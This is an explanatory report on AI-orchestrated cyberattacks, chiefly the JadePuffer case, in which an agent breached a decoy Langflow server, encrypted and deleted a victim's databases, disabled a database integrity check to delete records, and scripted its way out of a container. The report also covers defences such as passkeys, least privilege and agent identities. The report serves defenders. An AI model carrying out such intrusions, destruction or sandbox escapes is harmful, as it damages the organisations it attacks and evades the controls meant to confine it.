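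Several other groups have adopted ARTEX. CrowdStrike's *Unknown Threat Actor Uses AI-Driven ARTEX to Target South Korean Finance* (2026) describes a campaign in which attackers stole data from financial institutions. Microsoft's *ARTEX abuse expands as cybercriminals target financial sector* (2026) reports that Storm-3358, a group motivated by money, began using the framework against the financial sector in October. By 25 November, Microsoft's *What defenders need to know about ARTEX* (2026) named six groups that had abused it, including Salt Typhoon, the Chinese group that US agencies blame for break-ins at American telephone companies in 2024. North Korean groups also use it.

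Press reports have also linked ARTEX to attacks on American intelligence agencies, including the CIA, though Greig describes this use as alleged. He also quotes Microsoft's statement that ARTEX can get from first studying an organisation to lasting privileged access "in a matter of minutes". That statement describes what the tool is capable of. The times Microsoft published for Storm-0940's real victims were longer, at under three hours, but still shorter than most organisations take to respond.

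Microsoft's claim of low volume was probably right for the period its report covers, but it is now out of date. The reporting year ended in June, before ARTEX existed. Kapko reports that by 21 October, Microsoft's executive vice president Igor Tsyganskiy was writing of "a wave of AI-driven cyberattacks" since the start of the month and called the ConnectWise attack "one of many". Two known campaigns had each targeted hundreds of organisations by early November, when a Microsoft employee repeated the report's claim.

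AI-orchestrated intrusions could still be a small share of all intrusions. Nobody has published comparable counts of the two, and the attackers may never have entered most of the hundreds of targeted organisations mentioned above. EconoTimes' *Incident Responders Report Capacity Strain; Research Tracks AI Intrusions* (2026) relays an NBC News report that some organisations seeking emergency help after a breach were turned away. This suggests that serious incidents have increased overall, but the surge in newly disclosed vulnerabilities could account for some of the demand.

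The known cases may also give a distorted picture of how attackers use agents. By default, ARTEX doesn't hide its activity. It sends a large and varied burst of requests, often from one address, and repeats variations of the same technique at a speed no person could match. Microsoft considers this behaviour the most reliable sign that ARTEX is in use. If an attacker slowed an agent down, its activity would be much harder to distinguish from a person's, and investigators might never record the intrusion as AI-orchestrated.

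## Ransomware run by an AI agent

In the JadePuffer case, an AI agent carried out an attack through to the ransom note. A spy has finished most of the job after copying a company's files, but an extortionist must still get paid, usually by offering the victim a key that unlocks the files or a promise not to publish them.

### How ransomware crime divides its labour

A ransomware attack usually involves several criminal businesses. Developers write the program that encrypts files and run a "leak site", where they threaten to publish stolen data. They rent both to affiliates, who break into organisations, deploy the ransomware and share the ransom payments with them. Access brokers sell affiliates access to networks that have already been hacked. Security researchers call this arrangement ransomware as a service.

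Affiliates do most of the work that an AI agent might take over, and they can easily switch ransomware suppliers. Microsoft's *Beyond the ransomware* (2026) describes Storm-2570, an affiliate that used consistent tools and techniques in attacks with four ransomware brands (Qilin, DragonForce, Anubis and BERT).

Storm-1175, the group whose speed Microsoft cites in its annual report, uses rented ransomware called Medusa. According to Microsoft's *Storm-1175 focuses gaze on vulnerable web-facing assets in high-tempo Medusa ransomware operations* (2026), the group sometimes deploys Medusa within 24 hours of exploiting a web-facing flaw, but many of its attacks take five or six days. In that time it creates an administrator account, steals passwords, and spreads using the same remote-management tools as IT departments. It then disables antivirus software, copies data out, and installs Medusa across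 the network.

Microsoft attributes this pace to the group's use of newly disclosed vulnerabilities and doesn't describe any use of AI. Storm-1175 has exploited more than 16 vulnerabilities since 2023, including one in SAP's business software a day after its disclosure. Another was the BeyondTrust flaw that Hacktron AI's research agent found, so the group has benefited from AI at least indirectly. Still, people apparently ran these attacks themselves, so 24 hours is a useful benchmark for an attack run by an agent.

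### JadePuffer, stage by stage

On 1 July 2026, Sysdig published *JADEPUFFER*, an account of the attack by its director of threat research, Clark (2026). Sysdig uses the name for both the attacker and the campaign.

The agent got in through Langflow, a program for building AI agents. Attackers had also targeted Langflow in March, but this agent used an older flaw, CVE-2025-3248, which lets anyone who can reach a Langflow server run programs on it without logging in. CISA had listed the flaw as exploited since May 2025.

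The agent then searched the server for database passwords, cryptocurrency wallets, and keys to AI services and cloud platforms. It copied Langflow's own database and scanned the internal network. It opened a file store that still had its default password and found another set of access keys. It set up a scheduled task that contacted the attacker's server every 30 minutes.

The agent used the Langflow machine to attack its main target, a separate production server. This server ran a MySQL database and Nacos, a service that stores the settings a company's programs need to find and communicate with each other. The agent logged in to the database with the password for its root account, which has full control over the data. It tried several ways of taking over Nacos, including exploiting a flaw from 2021 and forging a login token. It gave up on the token after learning that the server used a custom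 signing key.

Another approach was to add a new administrator account directly to the Nacos database. The first attempt failed, probably because a helper program didn't run and the agent stored a blank where the scrambled form of the password should have been. Clark gives the exact times of what followed:

| Time from the failed login | What the agent did |
|---|---|
| 12 seconds before | Created the faulty administrator account |
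| 0 | Tried to log in and failed |
| 12 seconds after | Tried the default login and prepared a simpler password |
| 31 seconds after | Deleted the faulty account and created it again by another method |
| 42 seconds after | Logged in |

The agent next spent about eight minutes looking for a way from the database into the machine that hosted it. It then made encrypted copies of all 1,342 Nacos configuration items, deleted the originals and their history, and left a ransom note in the database with a Bitcoin address and an email contact. Two minutes later it replaced the note with one that gave the number of items.

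Finally, it deleted entire databases. According to comments in its code, these were "high-ROI" (high return on investment) targets whose data had already been copied to another server. Sysdig found no evidence of such a copy.

Crystal Morin, a strategist at Sysdig, said on The Microsoft Threat Intelligence Podcast episode *JADEPUFFER* (2026) that the agent took about 30 minutes to attack and destroy the production database. That leaves far less time to respond than Storm-1175's 24 hours, but Storm-1175 had to find its way through a whole network, while the agent already had the root password and was attacking a single server that was open to the internet.

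### The evidence that a model was driving

Clark offers four lines of evidence that a language model was running the attack. The first is that the agent's programs contained comments explaining each step and why one database mattered more than another. People rarely comment code they will use only once, while models often do. This is good evidence that a model wrote the code, but a person could have run it, as the intruder in the Huntress case did with an AI-written script.

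The speed and accuracy of the corrections are better evidence. A person would struggle to read an error, work out its cause and write 15 lines of new code in 31 seconds. A conventional program could respond faster, but not to a failure its author hadn't expected. The agent handled several different failures this way. When a database check blocked the deletion of data that other records depended on, the agent switched the check off, deleted the data and switched the check back on.

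The strongest evidence comes from text that Sysdig planted for the attacker to find. Clark said on the podcast that his team hid the location of a resource in an encoded paragraph of ordinary prose, sometimes in a rare language. The paragraph contained no web address or other pattern that a simple program could extract, so the attacker had to decode the text and understand it to find the location. Sysdig then saw the attacker go there, and the same thing happened in sessions weeks apart.

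Clark's fourth item, the payment address, is an open question because he says the model may have invented it or a person may have supplied it. He also cites the volume of activity. Sysdig recorded more than 600 separate payloads, the small programs the agent sent to carry out its next steps. These had different purposes and many responded to earlier results, which is stronger evidence than volume alone, since a script can also send 600 programs.

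This is convincing evidence that a model chose and wrote most of the individual steps, but much weaker evidence about what a person may have told the model to do between them. Someone could have typed "now encrypt the data" after the agent had taken over Nacos, and the payloads might have looked the same. Sysdig had no transcripts like those that revealed the operator's instructions in the VAPOR PANDA campaign.

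### What remains unknown

The Langflow server was almost certainly a decoy, since Sysdig had planted text on it and Clark's post refers to a file captured inside a "jail", a confined part of a system. Sysdig could therefore watch the first part of the attack closely. The database server belonged to someone else, and Sysdig's account of the attack on it relies on payloads and other material captured on the Langflow machine. The victim hasn't published its own account of the damage.

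Clark wrote that the origin of the root password was unknown and that Sysdig had not seen the agent collect it from the victim's systems. According to AInauten's *The ‘first’ AI-run ransomware attack still needed a human*, which summarises a later TechCrunch report, Clark said a person had supplied credentials that were already stolen. If so, the agent got the password from a person, but we still don't know who stole it or how.

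How the agent got the password matters because the password gave it control of the database before it had to solve any problem there. Finding such a password is some of the hardest work in an intrusion, so an agent that receives one from a person has much less left to do.

Nobody has publicly identified the person or group that configured the agent. Breached.Company (2026) reports that Sysdig couldn't determine which model the agent used or which company provided it. Without that information, an AI provider can't easily find or close the account used to run the agent. If the model was open-weight, there may be no such account.

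The Bitcoin address in the ransom note appears as an example in Bitcoin's documentation for developers. Language models have probably seen it many times in training, and a model asked to write a ransom note could easily have reproduced it. But the address also belongs to a working wallet, which has received about 46 bitcoins in 737 transactions. Its owner moves each deposit out immediately, and the wallet is now empty. Clark could not tell whether the model copied the example and the wallet belongs to a stranger, or the attacker controls the wallet and gave its address to the agent.

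### Why paying would not have recovered the data

Criminals who want to keep collecting ransoms need victims to believe that paying will restore their files. Their ransomware usually encrypts files with a random key, then encrypts that key with a public key. Only the matching private key, which the criminals keep on their own machines, can decrypt it. After the victim pays, the criminals can use the private key to recover the file key and restore the data.

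JadePuffer's agent skipped the second half of this procedure. It generated a random key and displayed it once in the program's output, but didn't save it or send it anywhere, so the attacker had no stored key to sell once the program ended. A copy might survive if the operator logged everything the agent read, but Clark concludes that the victim couldn't recover the configurations even by paying.

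Even if the key had survived, the victim could have recovered only the 1,342 configuration items. The agent had deleted the other databases without encrypting them, and Sysdig found no sign that anyone had saved a copy. If the payment address was invented, any ransom would have gone to someone who knew nothing about the attack.

The ransom note misdescribed much of the attack. According to the note, the agent had encrypted customer data as well as the configurations, but the captured payloads show it deleting databases. The note also named a stronger form of encryption than the database normally uses, but this made no practical difference because the key was gone.

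### ENCFORGE

The attacker soon returned to the same Langflow server with better tools. *JADEPUFFER evolves* (Clark, 2026) described the second attack on 20 July. In the first attack, the agent had encrypted data with a function built into the victim's database. This time it brought ENCFORGE, a purpose-built ransomware program that searches a whole machine for files to encrypt.

ENCFORGE looks for about 180 file types, including trained AI models, the datasets used to train them, and the indexes that AI applications use to search documents by meaning. Clark describes it as ransomware built specifically for AI infrastructure. He lists only 22 AI-related types, about one in eight of the total, so most of the targets are other kinds of file. But the inclusion of AI files was clearly deliberate, because the program's help text uses two AI model formats as its examples when explaining how to add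 file types.

Sysdig estimates that rebuilding one production-ready model would cost a company between $75,000 and $500,000, mostly for computing and engineers' time. The estimate assumes that the company has no usable backup. A trained model is a file, so a company that keeps a separate copy can restore it. It would lose only the training done since that copy was made, although that could be weeks or months of work. The loss would be worst for a company that stores the model, its training data and all copies on one machine.

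ENCFORGE also corrects the earlier mistake with the key by encrypting each file's key with a public key, so whoever holds the private key can restore the files. The program can't send data over a network, and Sysdig saw no leak site and no sign that the attacker stole data in this session. Most ransomware groups also threaten to publish stolen data, so JadePuffer still had less leverage than a typical Medusa affiliate.

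The agent, which was confined to a container, adapted again when it failed to download ENCFORGE to the server. In about five and a half minutes, it wrote a series of scripts, each fixing a fault in the previous one, until it had a way to reach the host machine and run the ransomware there.

On the podcast, Clark said the machine had no AI models on it. The server was probably a decoy, so this second attack is evidence of what the attacker intended and could build, but not of a company losing its models. Clark thought it likely that AI had written ENCFORGE, but declined to say that it had, because it's hard to tell from a compiled program.

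The two attacks are strongly linked, as they came from the same internet address and both ransom notes gave the same contact email. The attacker therefore probably chose the email address, rather than the model making it up during the first attack. ENCFORGE's note leaves out the Bitcoin address and tells victims to write for payment instructions. This fits the theory that the Bitcoin address in the first note was a mistake, but doesn't prove it.

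### The destruction in Azure

Microsoft later connected JadePuffer to an attack on one of its cloud customers. *Storm-3168* (Weizman and Mudi, 2026), published on 25 September, presents the company's findings and uses that name for the group. The attack took place in early June and lasted about 18 hours. The attackers used two service principals, which are application accounts, so how much they could destroy depended on those accounts' permissions.

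The Hacker News' *JADEPUFFER-Linked Attackers Used Compromised Service Principals to Delete Azure Resources* (2026) describes the sequence of the attack. The first service principal used more than 300 read operations over nearly 16 hours to list the victim's virtual machines and other resources. The second began searching 90 minutes after the first and listed machines across two subscriptions in five seconds. After about 16 hours, it looked through the settings of web applications, probably for credentials. It then carried out more than 150 operations in 35 minutes to destroy resources or collect credentials.

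The main burst of destruction lasted about seven minutes and included over 100 attempts to delete storage accounts. Most of the targeted accounts were lost. The attackers also tried to delete several databases, but every attempt failed because the requests used a version of Azure's programming interface that didn't support that operation.

Speed alone doesn't show that an AI agent made these decisions, because a short conventional script can delete 100 storage accounts in seven minutes. The search before the deletions was slow, at about 19 read operations an hour, half the rate CrowdStrike's research gives for a human attacker. The failed database deletions also seem inconsistent with Sysdig's description of an agent that reads each error and fixes its cause. The agent may have ignored the errors, or it may have handed the deletions to a script that couldn't respond to them.

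It's also unclear whether this attack was ransomware. EconoTimes' *Microsoft Details AI-Enabled Cyberattacks on Cloud Systems and Email* (2026) reports that Microsoft found no ransom note and couldn't verify whether the attackers had taken any data. The attackers may have meant to demand a ransom and failed to, or wanted only to cause damage.

Human attackers had already used a similar method of extortion. Microsoft's *Storm-0501’s evolving techniques lead to cloud-based ransomware* (2025) described one such attack on a cloud environment in August 2025. According to Digital Watch's *Storm-0501 wipes Azure data after ransomware attack*, the group copied the victim's data, deleted the originals and their backups, and encrypted what it couldn't delete. It then contacted the victim over Teams. Storm-0501 had kept a copy it could sell, whereas Storm-3168 apparently destroyed data without securing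 a copy.

The table compares the human-run benchmark with the two attacks that did real damage.

| Attack | Starting point | Time to the damage | Length of the destructive stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Storm-1175 | A flaw in a web-facing system | As little as 24 hours, often five or six days | Not stated |
| JadePuffer, database server | Root password already in hand | About 30 minutes, including the destruction | Part of the 30 minutes |
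| Storm-3168, Azure | Two compromised service principals | More than 16 hours | About seven minutes |

The whole Azure attack was only slightly faster than Storm-1175's quickest cases, even though the attackers started with working accounts. Defenders would have had most of a day to act if they had noticed the first unusual searches, but only a few minutes if they had noticed nothing until storage accounts began to disappear.

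Microsoft dates the first real-world autonomous attacks to July 2026, but that is when Sysdig published its account. The Azure attack came about a month earlier, and Sysdig must have observed its own case before publishing on 1 July, so both fall within the year that Microsoft's annual report covers. The Hacker News reports that Microsoft calls the Azure attack an evolution of the group's methods, but the Azure attack may have come first, since nobody has published a date for the attack on the database server.

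### How autonomous the attacks were

Sysdig called JadePuffer the first documented case of "agentic ransomware", an extortion operation that a language model ran from start to finish. Some coverage went further, with Constantin (2026) writing in *AI agent ran a full ransomware attack solo, Sysdig says* that the model had planned and executed the operation with no human at the keyboard.

Critics replied that a person had made the important decisions. Silicon Canals, relaying TechCrunch's report, wrote that someone had set up the operation, chosen the target, and provided the control server and credentials. *The “first” fully agentic ransomware is here, but we aren’t panicking (yet)* (Scholes, 2026) cites Aaron Walton of the security company Expel, who pointed out that a human operator still directs the model. Clark told the podcast that "there's always a human behind it" but that the important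 difference lay in the attacker's tools.

The two sides are mostly describing different parts of the attack. Sysdig's evidence covers the steps between the break-in and the ransom note, and it supports a high degree of autonomy there. Its critics are talking about who wanted the attack, picked the victim and paid for the servers, and in those respects the model depended on people. "AI-orchestrated" fits the case well because the term allows for human direction, which "fully autonomous" rules out.

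"First" can only mean the first case that researchers have documented. Clark said on the podcast that Sysdig was tracking over 100 attackers who used AI agents, most of whom had stopped at exploiting a flaw and stealing credentials. An earlier agent may well have gone further on a machine that nobody was monitoring.

The dispute has limited practical importance for victims. *Researchers Claim First Fully Agentic Ransomware* (Muncaster, 2026) quotes Heath Renfrow of the recovery company Fenix24, who argues that organisations shouldn't focus only on whether an attacker is "AI-powered", because the stolen credentials and destroyed data are the same either way. The dispute matters more for predicting how many attacks there will be. If a person has to supply a target and a password each time, the supply of stolen passwords still limits the number of attacks. An agent that finds its own targets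 and passwords would remove that limit.

### What the cases show about cost and skill

Clark argues that attackers no longer need skill to run ransomware, only enough money to run an agent. With stolen access to an AI service, they could pay almost nothing. JadePuffer's agent searched for such access in the first stage of its attack, so one successful attack could supply the computing power for the next.

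The case supports part of this argument. Walton considers the operator distinctly unskilled, citing the missing decryption key and payment address. If he is right, someone with little ability still destroyed a production database, moved between machines and got past several technical obstacles. The agent also supplied specialist knowledge. It immediately recognised and opened a type of file store that Clark said he hadn't been very familiar with.

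But careless administration made the agent's attack easier. The Langflow flaw was more than a year old, the file store still had its default password, and the database accepted root logins from the internet. Criminals were already extorting the owners of exposed databases before AI agents were available. Clark compares the email address in the ransom note with those of older campaigns, which reused their contact addresses across thousands of victims. With a root password, a simple script could have deleted the databases and left a note. The agent's contribution is clearer in its work on Nacos and its attempts to reach other machines.

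The lost key shows that an agent can make destruction easier without making extortion profitable. To break even, a criminal needs a ransom of at least roughly c ÷ p, where c is the cost of one attack and p is the chance that the victim pays.

| Invented case | Cost per attack | Chance of payment | Ransom needed to break even |
|---|---|---|---|
| A person working for five days | $2,500 | 10% | $25,000 |
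| An agent that keeps the key | $50 | 10% | $500 |
| An agent that loses the key | $50 | 0.1% | $50,000 |

In the second case, even a very small business becomes worth attacking. Morin similarly predicted on the podcast that ransomware could now reach "anyone and everyone". In the third case, even cheap attacks lose money, because victims stop paying once they learn that payment is useless. Victims are still harmed, however, if an attacker doesn't understand the economics and attacks anyway.

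With ENCFORGE, the attacker fixed the key handling within weeks, so this mistake probably won't affect criminals' profits from AI for long. The noise agents make may be a more lasting weakness. Clark said that agents try every approach they can think of, including many that fail, and that asking a model to be stealthy makes it more likely to refuse. Attackers could get fewer refusals by using models without such restrictions.

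Unskilled criminals may also be able to rent an agent instead of configuring one. EconoTimes reports that EvilTokens, the phishing service launched in February 2026, was built around a chatbot that read stolen inboxes to find promising targets for fraud. Customers paid $1,500 to join, plus a recurring $500 fee. Microsoft linked the service to more than 12,000 compromised inboxes and worked with partners to seize 50 of its websites. A ransomware developer could offer an attacking agent on similar terms, with the key storage and payment handling already built in.

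## Controlling accounts and permissions

An attacker with a valid account doesn't need an exploit, because the victim's systems accept the attacker's requests as genuine. JadePuffer's agent had the root password to the database it destroyed. Storm-0940 signed in to other organisations' tenants with a backup application's credentials, and Storm-3168 deleted storage accounts through two service principals.

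A well-run system checks who is making a request and whether their account has permission to make it. Once an attacker has signed in with a stolen account, only its permissions limit what they can do. An AI agent can list those permissions and start using them within minutes, so the organisation has little time to revoke them.

For this reason, Microsoft calls identity "the primary control plane for defense" in the report's takeaways. The control plane here is the place where an organisation decides who may do what across all its systems. Microsoft adds that attackers exploit "unnecessary privileges, persistent access, and weak identity governance". Persistent access, which security staff also call "standing access", means permissions that an account holds all the time and not only when a task needs them. The longest part of the report's cybercrime chapter, at six pages, is titled "Legitimate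 access becomes the threat". *Defending against AI-fueled cyberattacks requires focus on identity, data governance, Microsoft says* (Geller, 2026) also presented identity as one of the report's two main priorities for defenders.

Microsoft recommends phishing-resistant multifactor authentication (MFA), separate tiers for administrators, tight control of powerful permissions, and regular removal of unneeded accounts and access. Phishing-resistant MFA makes an account harder to steal, while the other measures limit what an attacker can do with a stolen account.

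### How a passkey defeats a relayed sign-in

Attackers can relay a code or a phone approval because neither depends on which site is asking for it. A passkey does, because it uses a pair of mathematically linked keys that belong to one site:

1. When the user registers, the user's device creates the two keys. The site stores the public key. The device or a password manager keeps the private key, along with the site's address.
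2. When the user signs in, the site sends a random number for the device to sign.
3. The browser checks the address of the page and looks only for passkeys that belong to that address.
4. The user unlocks the passkey with a fingerprint, face scan or PIN, and the device signs the random number together with the site's address.
5. The site uses the public key to check the signature. It also checks that the number is the one it sent and that the address is its own.

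If an employee follows a link to a perfect copy of the company's sign-in page, the attacker's server can pass on the random number from the real site, but the browser will find no passkey for the attacker's address. If a faulty browser signed the request anyway, the signature would contain the wrong address and the real site would reject it. The employee also has no code to give away, however convincing the message or caller is.

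The organisation has to require the passkey, though, not just offer it. If an account still accepts text-message codes, an attacker can use the fake page to tell the user that the passkey isn't working and ask for a code.

Passkeys also don't prevent device code phishing, because the victim signs in on the real sign-in page. In its advice on passkey-themed attacks, Microsoft recommends blocking device code sign-ins except where a business explicitly needs them.

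### Limiting what a stolen account can do

In tiered administration, an organisation groups its systems by how much damage an intruder could do by controlling them. The top tier usually contains the directory and other systems that control everyone's access. Servers and business applications come next, followed by employees' computers. An administrator has a separate account for each tier and never uses a higher-tier account on a lower-tier machine.

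Separating administrator accounts from everyday accounts matters because an intruder who controls a laptop can collect the passwords and session tokens that people use on it. If the person who manages the directory reads email from the same account, one successful phishing message may give the attacker control of the directory. With separate accounts, the attacker gets the mailbox but still has to find a way to gain administrator rights.

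Most administrators need their strongest permissions for only a small part of the week. Under "just-in-time" access, an administrator requests a role for a particular task, and the system removes the role after a set period. If an administrator needs a role for two hours a week, someone who stole the account could use the role only during those two hours, instead of all 168.

That calculation holds only if the thief can't request the role too. An agent in control of the account could fill in the request within seconds. Temporary access therefore gives defenders little more than an extra log entry unless the organisation also requires a check that the agent can't pass, such as a new passkey sign-in or a colleague's approval.

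Removing unused accounts is simpler in principle. When people change jobs or projects end, the accounts and permissions often remain, and nobody is likely to notice a strange sign-in to an account with no regular user. However, it can be hard to tell whether something still depends on the account. Disabling an account is easy to reverse, so an administrator can disable it for a month before deleting it.

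### Storm-2949: from a password reset to the whole cloud

In May 2026, Microsoft described how a group it calls Storm-2949 used a few deceptive password resets to breach an organisation's Microsoft 365 and Azure systems. The group relied mainly on legitimate administrative features instead of traditional malware. In its description, Microsoft mentions custom scripts but not AI.

Many organisations let employees reset a forgotten password themselves by approving a prompt on their phone. According to Microsoft, Storm-2949 very likely started resets in employees' names and persuaded them to approve the prompts, perhaps by posing as IT support. It then locked each employee out by choosing a new password, removing the employee's sign-in methods and registering an authenticator app on its own device. The victims included IT staff and senior leaders.

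The group used a script to search the directory for other valuable accounts and took over three more in the same way. It downloaded files from each account, in one case thousands in a single action. Some of the accounts also had powerful roles in Azure, so the group moved on to the organisation's production systems.

The group's main target there was a web application that held sensitive data. Several direct attempts failed, probably because of network restrictions. The group also broke into smaller related applications but didn't find what it wanted. It then turned to a key vault on which one of the stolen accounts had the Owner role. Within four minutes, it had changed the vault's access settings and read dozens of secrets. Microsoft believes these included the credentials that finally got it into the main application.

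The table matches the main steps with the controls. Two of the steps failed in the real attack because an account didn't have enough permissions. The other entries in the last column are estimates.

| Storm-2949's step | Result | Effect of tighter control |
|---|---|---|
| Reset passwords and registered its own authenticator app | Took over several accounts | Requiring a passkey or a company device to register a sign-in method would probably have stopped it |
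| Moved from employees' files to Azure with the same accounts | Gained powerful Azure roles | Separate administrator accounts would have confined it to the files at first |
| Tried to add credentials to a service principal | Failed | The stolen account lacked permission |
| Used the Owner role on a key vault | Read dozens of secrets in four minutes | A temporary role that needed a colleague's approval would have delayed or exposed it |
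| Tried to read the vault through a virtual machine's own identity | Failed | The machine's identity lacked permission |
| Opened a database and storage accounts to its own addresses | Copied data over several days | Narrower roles could have prevented the changes |

Requiring passkeys at sign-in might not have been enough here, because the group attacked the process for replacing sign-in methods. A weak recovery process leaves an account vulnerable even if sign-in itself is secure.

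The two failures are unusually good evidence for least privilege because they happened in a real attack. They also show its limits, since the group looked for another route each time, and a single account with too many permissions on one vault made up for both failures. An AI agent could search for such an account faster than the people behind Storm-2949 did.

### Accounts that belong to applications

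Passkeys and phone approvals can't protect a service principal, which usually signs in with a stored secret or certificate. Applications may also have much broader access than any employee, such as permission to read every mailbox in the organisation. Microsoft recommends regular reviews of service principals that can read all mail, all files or the whole directory.

Azure can give an application or virtual machine a "managed identity", whose credentials Azure creates and replaces itself. Developers never handle a secret, so they can't accidentally publish one on GitHub, where attackers used ARTEX to search for secrets. But an intruder who controls the machine can still use its identity, as Storm-2949 tried to do.

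When an application does need a secret, the organisation can replace it regularly. A secret that changes every 30 days is useful to a thief for 15 days on average, if the theft happens at a random time. Regular replacement helps with old leaks, such as a key in a forgotten project, but does little against an agent that finds a fresh key and uses it within minutes. After a leak, the organisation has to cancel the secret. Deleting the file that contains it isn't enough, because GitHub projects keep earlier versions and someone may already have a copy.

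Applications from outside suppliers are harder to control. ConnectWise's customers couldn't have protected its backup application by giving their own staff passkeys, because the attackers signed in with the supplier's credentials. Least privilege can reduce the damage such an application can do, but not prevent it entirely, because a backup product needs permission to read nearly everything it protects and to make changes when it restores data.

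Employees can also expose their data by clicking "accept" when an unfamiliar application asks for access to it. Microsoft recommends requiring an administrator's approval for these requests.

### What an agent could delete in seven minutes

Storm-3168 attempted over 100 deletions in seven minutes, or roughly 14 a minute. The example in this table assumes that an attacker's agent works at that speed, every attempt succeeds, and nobody intervenes. The permissions are invented.

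| What the stolen service principal may do | Storage accounts deleted in seven minutes | Time needed |
|---|---|---|
| Act as owner of 100 accounts at all times | 100 | 7 minutes |
| Act as owner of five accounts during a one-hour task | 5 | 21 seconds |
| The same, after the hour has ended | 0 | – |
| Read 100 accounts but change nothing | 0 | – |

The number of accounts lost is the smaller of v × t and R, where v is the number of deletions per minute, t is the time in minutes, and R is the number of accounts the service principal has permission to delete. AI can raise v, but it can't raise R without finding more permissions. With R at five, an agent ten times as fast would still delete only five accounts, though it would finish in two seconds.

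The time limit is less reliable than the limit on the number of accounts. If the task runs for one hour a day, an attacker who steals the credentials at a random moment has a one in 24 chance of finding the permission active. But an attacker who stays for 16 hours, about as long as Storm-3168 spent before its destructive stage, has a 71% chance of overlapping with at least part of that hour. An agent can check constantly until the permission becomes active. Temporary access works best when the organisation notices the intruder before the next task begins.

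The Owner role in Azure also lets its holder assign roles to others. During the one-hour task, an agent could therefore grant another account permanent control over the same five storage accounts. A role that can manage storage but not grant access would prevent this. According to the law firm Mishcon de Reya, Storm-0501 assigned itself Owner roles across the victim's Azure environment in its cloud extortion attack.

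Read-only access is also dangerous. The agent in the last row can't delete anything, but it can start copying data from all 100 accounts, which may be all a spy or extortionist wants.

An organisation could also replace the one powerful service principal with 20 that control five storage accounts each. A thief would then need 20 secrets to delete everything. But one stolen employee account could still expose all 20 if the organisation kept them in a single vault and the account had the Owner role on it, a setup much like the one Storm-2949 found.

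### Identities for AI agents

Companies are also creating their own agents, which need accounts to read email, update records or run software. The Microsoft cheat sheet reports that 88% of enterprises are experimenting with agents, and cites industry projections of about 1.3 billion agents in production by 2028. Even a small fraction of that number would add many accounts for organisations to manage. An attacker who takes control of a company's agent can use whatever access the company gave it.

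Microsoft's first rule is that each agent needs its own identity and shouldn't use an employee's. For example, an agent that books travel through a finance manager's account can also open payroll files and approve invoices, because the manager can. If someone tricks the agent into sending out a payroll file, the manager's name will appear in the logs. The company also can't block the agent without locking out the manager. If the agent has its own account, the company can limit its access to the calendar and the travel system.

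Each agent also needs a named human sponsor who knows what it is for and can decide whether it should still exist. Without one, an agent is likely to outlast its project, as old service principals do. When a sponsor leaves the company, someone else must take over the agent or switch it off.

A sponsor can't review every action of an agent that makes hundreds of requests an hour, so this rule improves accountability more than it prevents sudden damage. To prevent such damage, the company has to limit the agent's permissions and be able to withdraw them quickly.

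### Why access continues after revocation

The cheat sheet also covers revocation latency, the delay between withdrawing access and the access actually ending. After a successful sign-in, the identity service issues a token, which works like a signed pass with an expiry time. The delay arises because many services check only the token's signature and expiry time. Checking every request with the identity service would slow them down. If an administrator disables an account at 10:00 and its token expires at 10:50, some services may keep accepting the token for another 50 minutes.

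A delay in cancelling access mattered less when intruders worked at human speed. At Storm-3168's rate of deletion, an hour's delay leaves time for about 860 deletions, five minutes for 71 and one minute for 14. A company can reduce the delay by issuing tokens that expire sooner, or by using services that accept immediate cancellations. With shorter-lived tokens, however, everyone loses access sooner if the identity service fails.

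A passkey verifies the user only at sign-in. Malware on an employee's computer can wait for a genuine sign-in and then copy the session token, letting an attacker use the session without the passkey. Microsoft recommends requiring a company-managed device for email and files, which makes a stolen token harder to use on an attacker's machine.

An intruder may also have prepared other ways back in. Microsoft found that attackers who stole tokens through device code phishing often created inbox rules to redirect or hide the victim's email. Similarly, disabling an agent's account may not cut off access if the agent has already created new credentials or passed its tokens to other agents.

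### Passkey enrolment as a lure

Many employees have never set up a passkey, and their employers are now asking them to. *Vishing actors target Entra passkey enrollment* (Bordjiba, 2026), an analysis for the sign-in company Okta, reports that since May 2026 Microsoft has let administrators prompt users to register one at sign-in, in some cases by default. This makes a call from "the IT help desk" about a new passkey sound plausible.

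Bordjiba examined a phishing kit that criminals have used in such calls since April. The caller sends the victim to a copy of the employer's Microsoft sign-in page. The caller or an accomplice probably enters the captured password on the real site, sees what second check it requires, and makes the fake page prompt for it. The fake page contacts the criminals' server every second for instructions, so what the victim sees matches what the caller says.

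Once the criminals are in, the fake site appears to create a passkey. It gives the victim a list of words to save as a "recovery key" and then asks for the last word. Microsoft's real process includes no such step. Bordjiba thinks the task probably keeps the victim busy while the criminals register their own passkey on the real account. Okta recommends notifying users of every change to their sign-in methods, but in this case Microsoft's genuine email about the new passkey seems to confirm that the victim's setup worked.

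Okta reconstructed this sequence from the kit's code and hadn't directly observed attackers using the kit to take over a Microsoft account. Microsoft has seen real intrusions since May by several groups linked to data extortion. In these intrusions, the attackers often used passkey registration only as a pretext for a relayed sign-in or device code phishing.

Microsoft's timeline of one intrusion shows how quickly a single sign-in can lead to the rest of an account:

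| Minutes after the first sign-in attempt | What the attacker reached |
|---|---|
| 1 | A working session, after a relayed MFA check |
| 2 | The list of applications the employee could use |
| 4 | The employee's sign-in and security information |
| 11 | Company document sites and the mailbox |
| 14 | A portal for internal applications and virtual desktops |

Microsoft says the sign-in records don't prove that the attacker opened every document or application on this route. In the wider campaign, the attackers kept copying data for hours or days. They usually copied fewer than 1,000 files or emails an hour, which probably helped them pass for normal users. They used automated tools, but Microsoft doesn't say that AI ran them.

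The attackers also registered their own phone number, authenticator app or code generator on the account. In a log from 4 September 2026, the new code generator appeared less than three minutes after someone had last used the employee's own authenticator app. In another case, the attackers apparently added their method days before the main intrusion.

Resetting a stolen password doesn't remove these additions. In SC Media's *Okta warns of vishing scheme that extorts data*, Maggie McDaniel of the security company iCounter points out that most recovery plans assume a new password and token will solve the problem. She says the victim enrols the attacker's passkey, while Bordjiba thinks the attacker does it. Either way, the organisation also has to find and delete the unauthorised passkey.

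Neither scheme breaks the passkey itself, and both work best on accounts that still accept weaker methods. Microsoft therefore advises companies to protect registration at least as strictly as sign-in, for example by requiring an existing phishing-resistant method, a company-managed device or a known location. New employees and people who have lost their devices have no passkey to show, so their security still depends on how carefully the help desk checks who is asking.

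### Systems that can't use passkeys

Some older email programs, network equipment and industrial machines accept only a password. Their owners can place them behind a gateway that requires a modern sign-in, restrict which machines may connect to them, or replace them. Replacing a system can take years when it controls a factory or a hospital device. A gateway helps only if an intruder can't bypass it.

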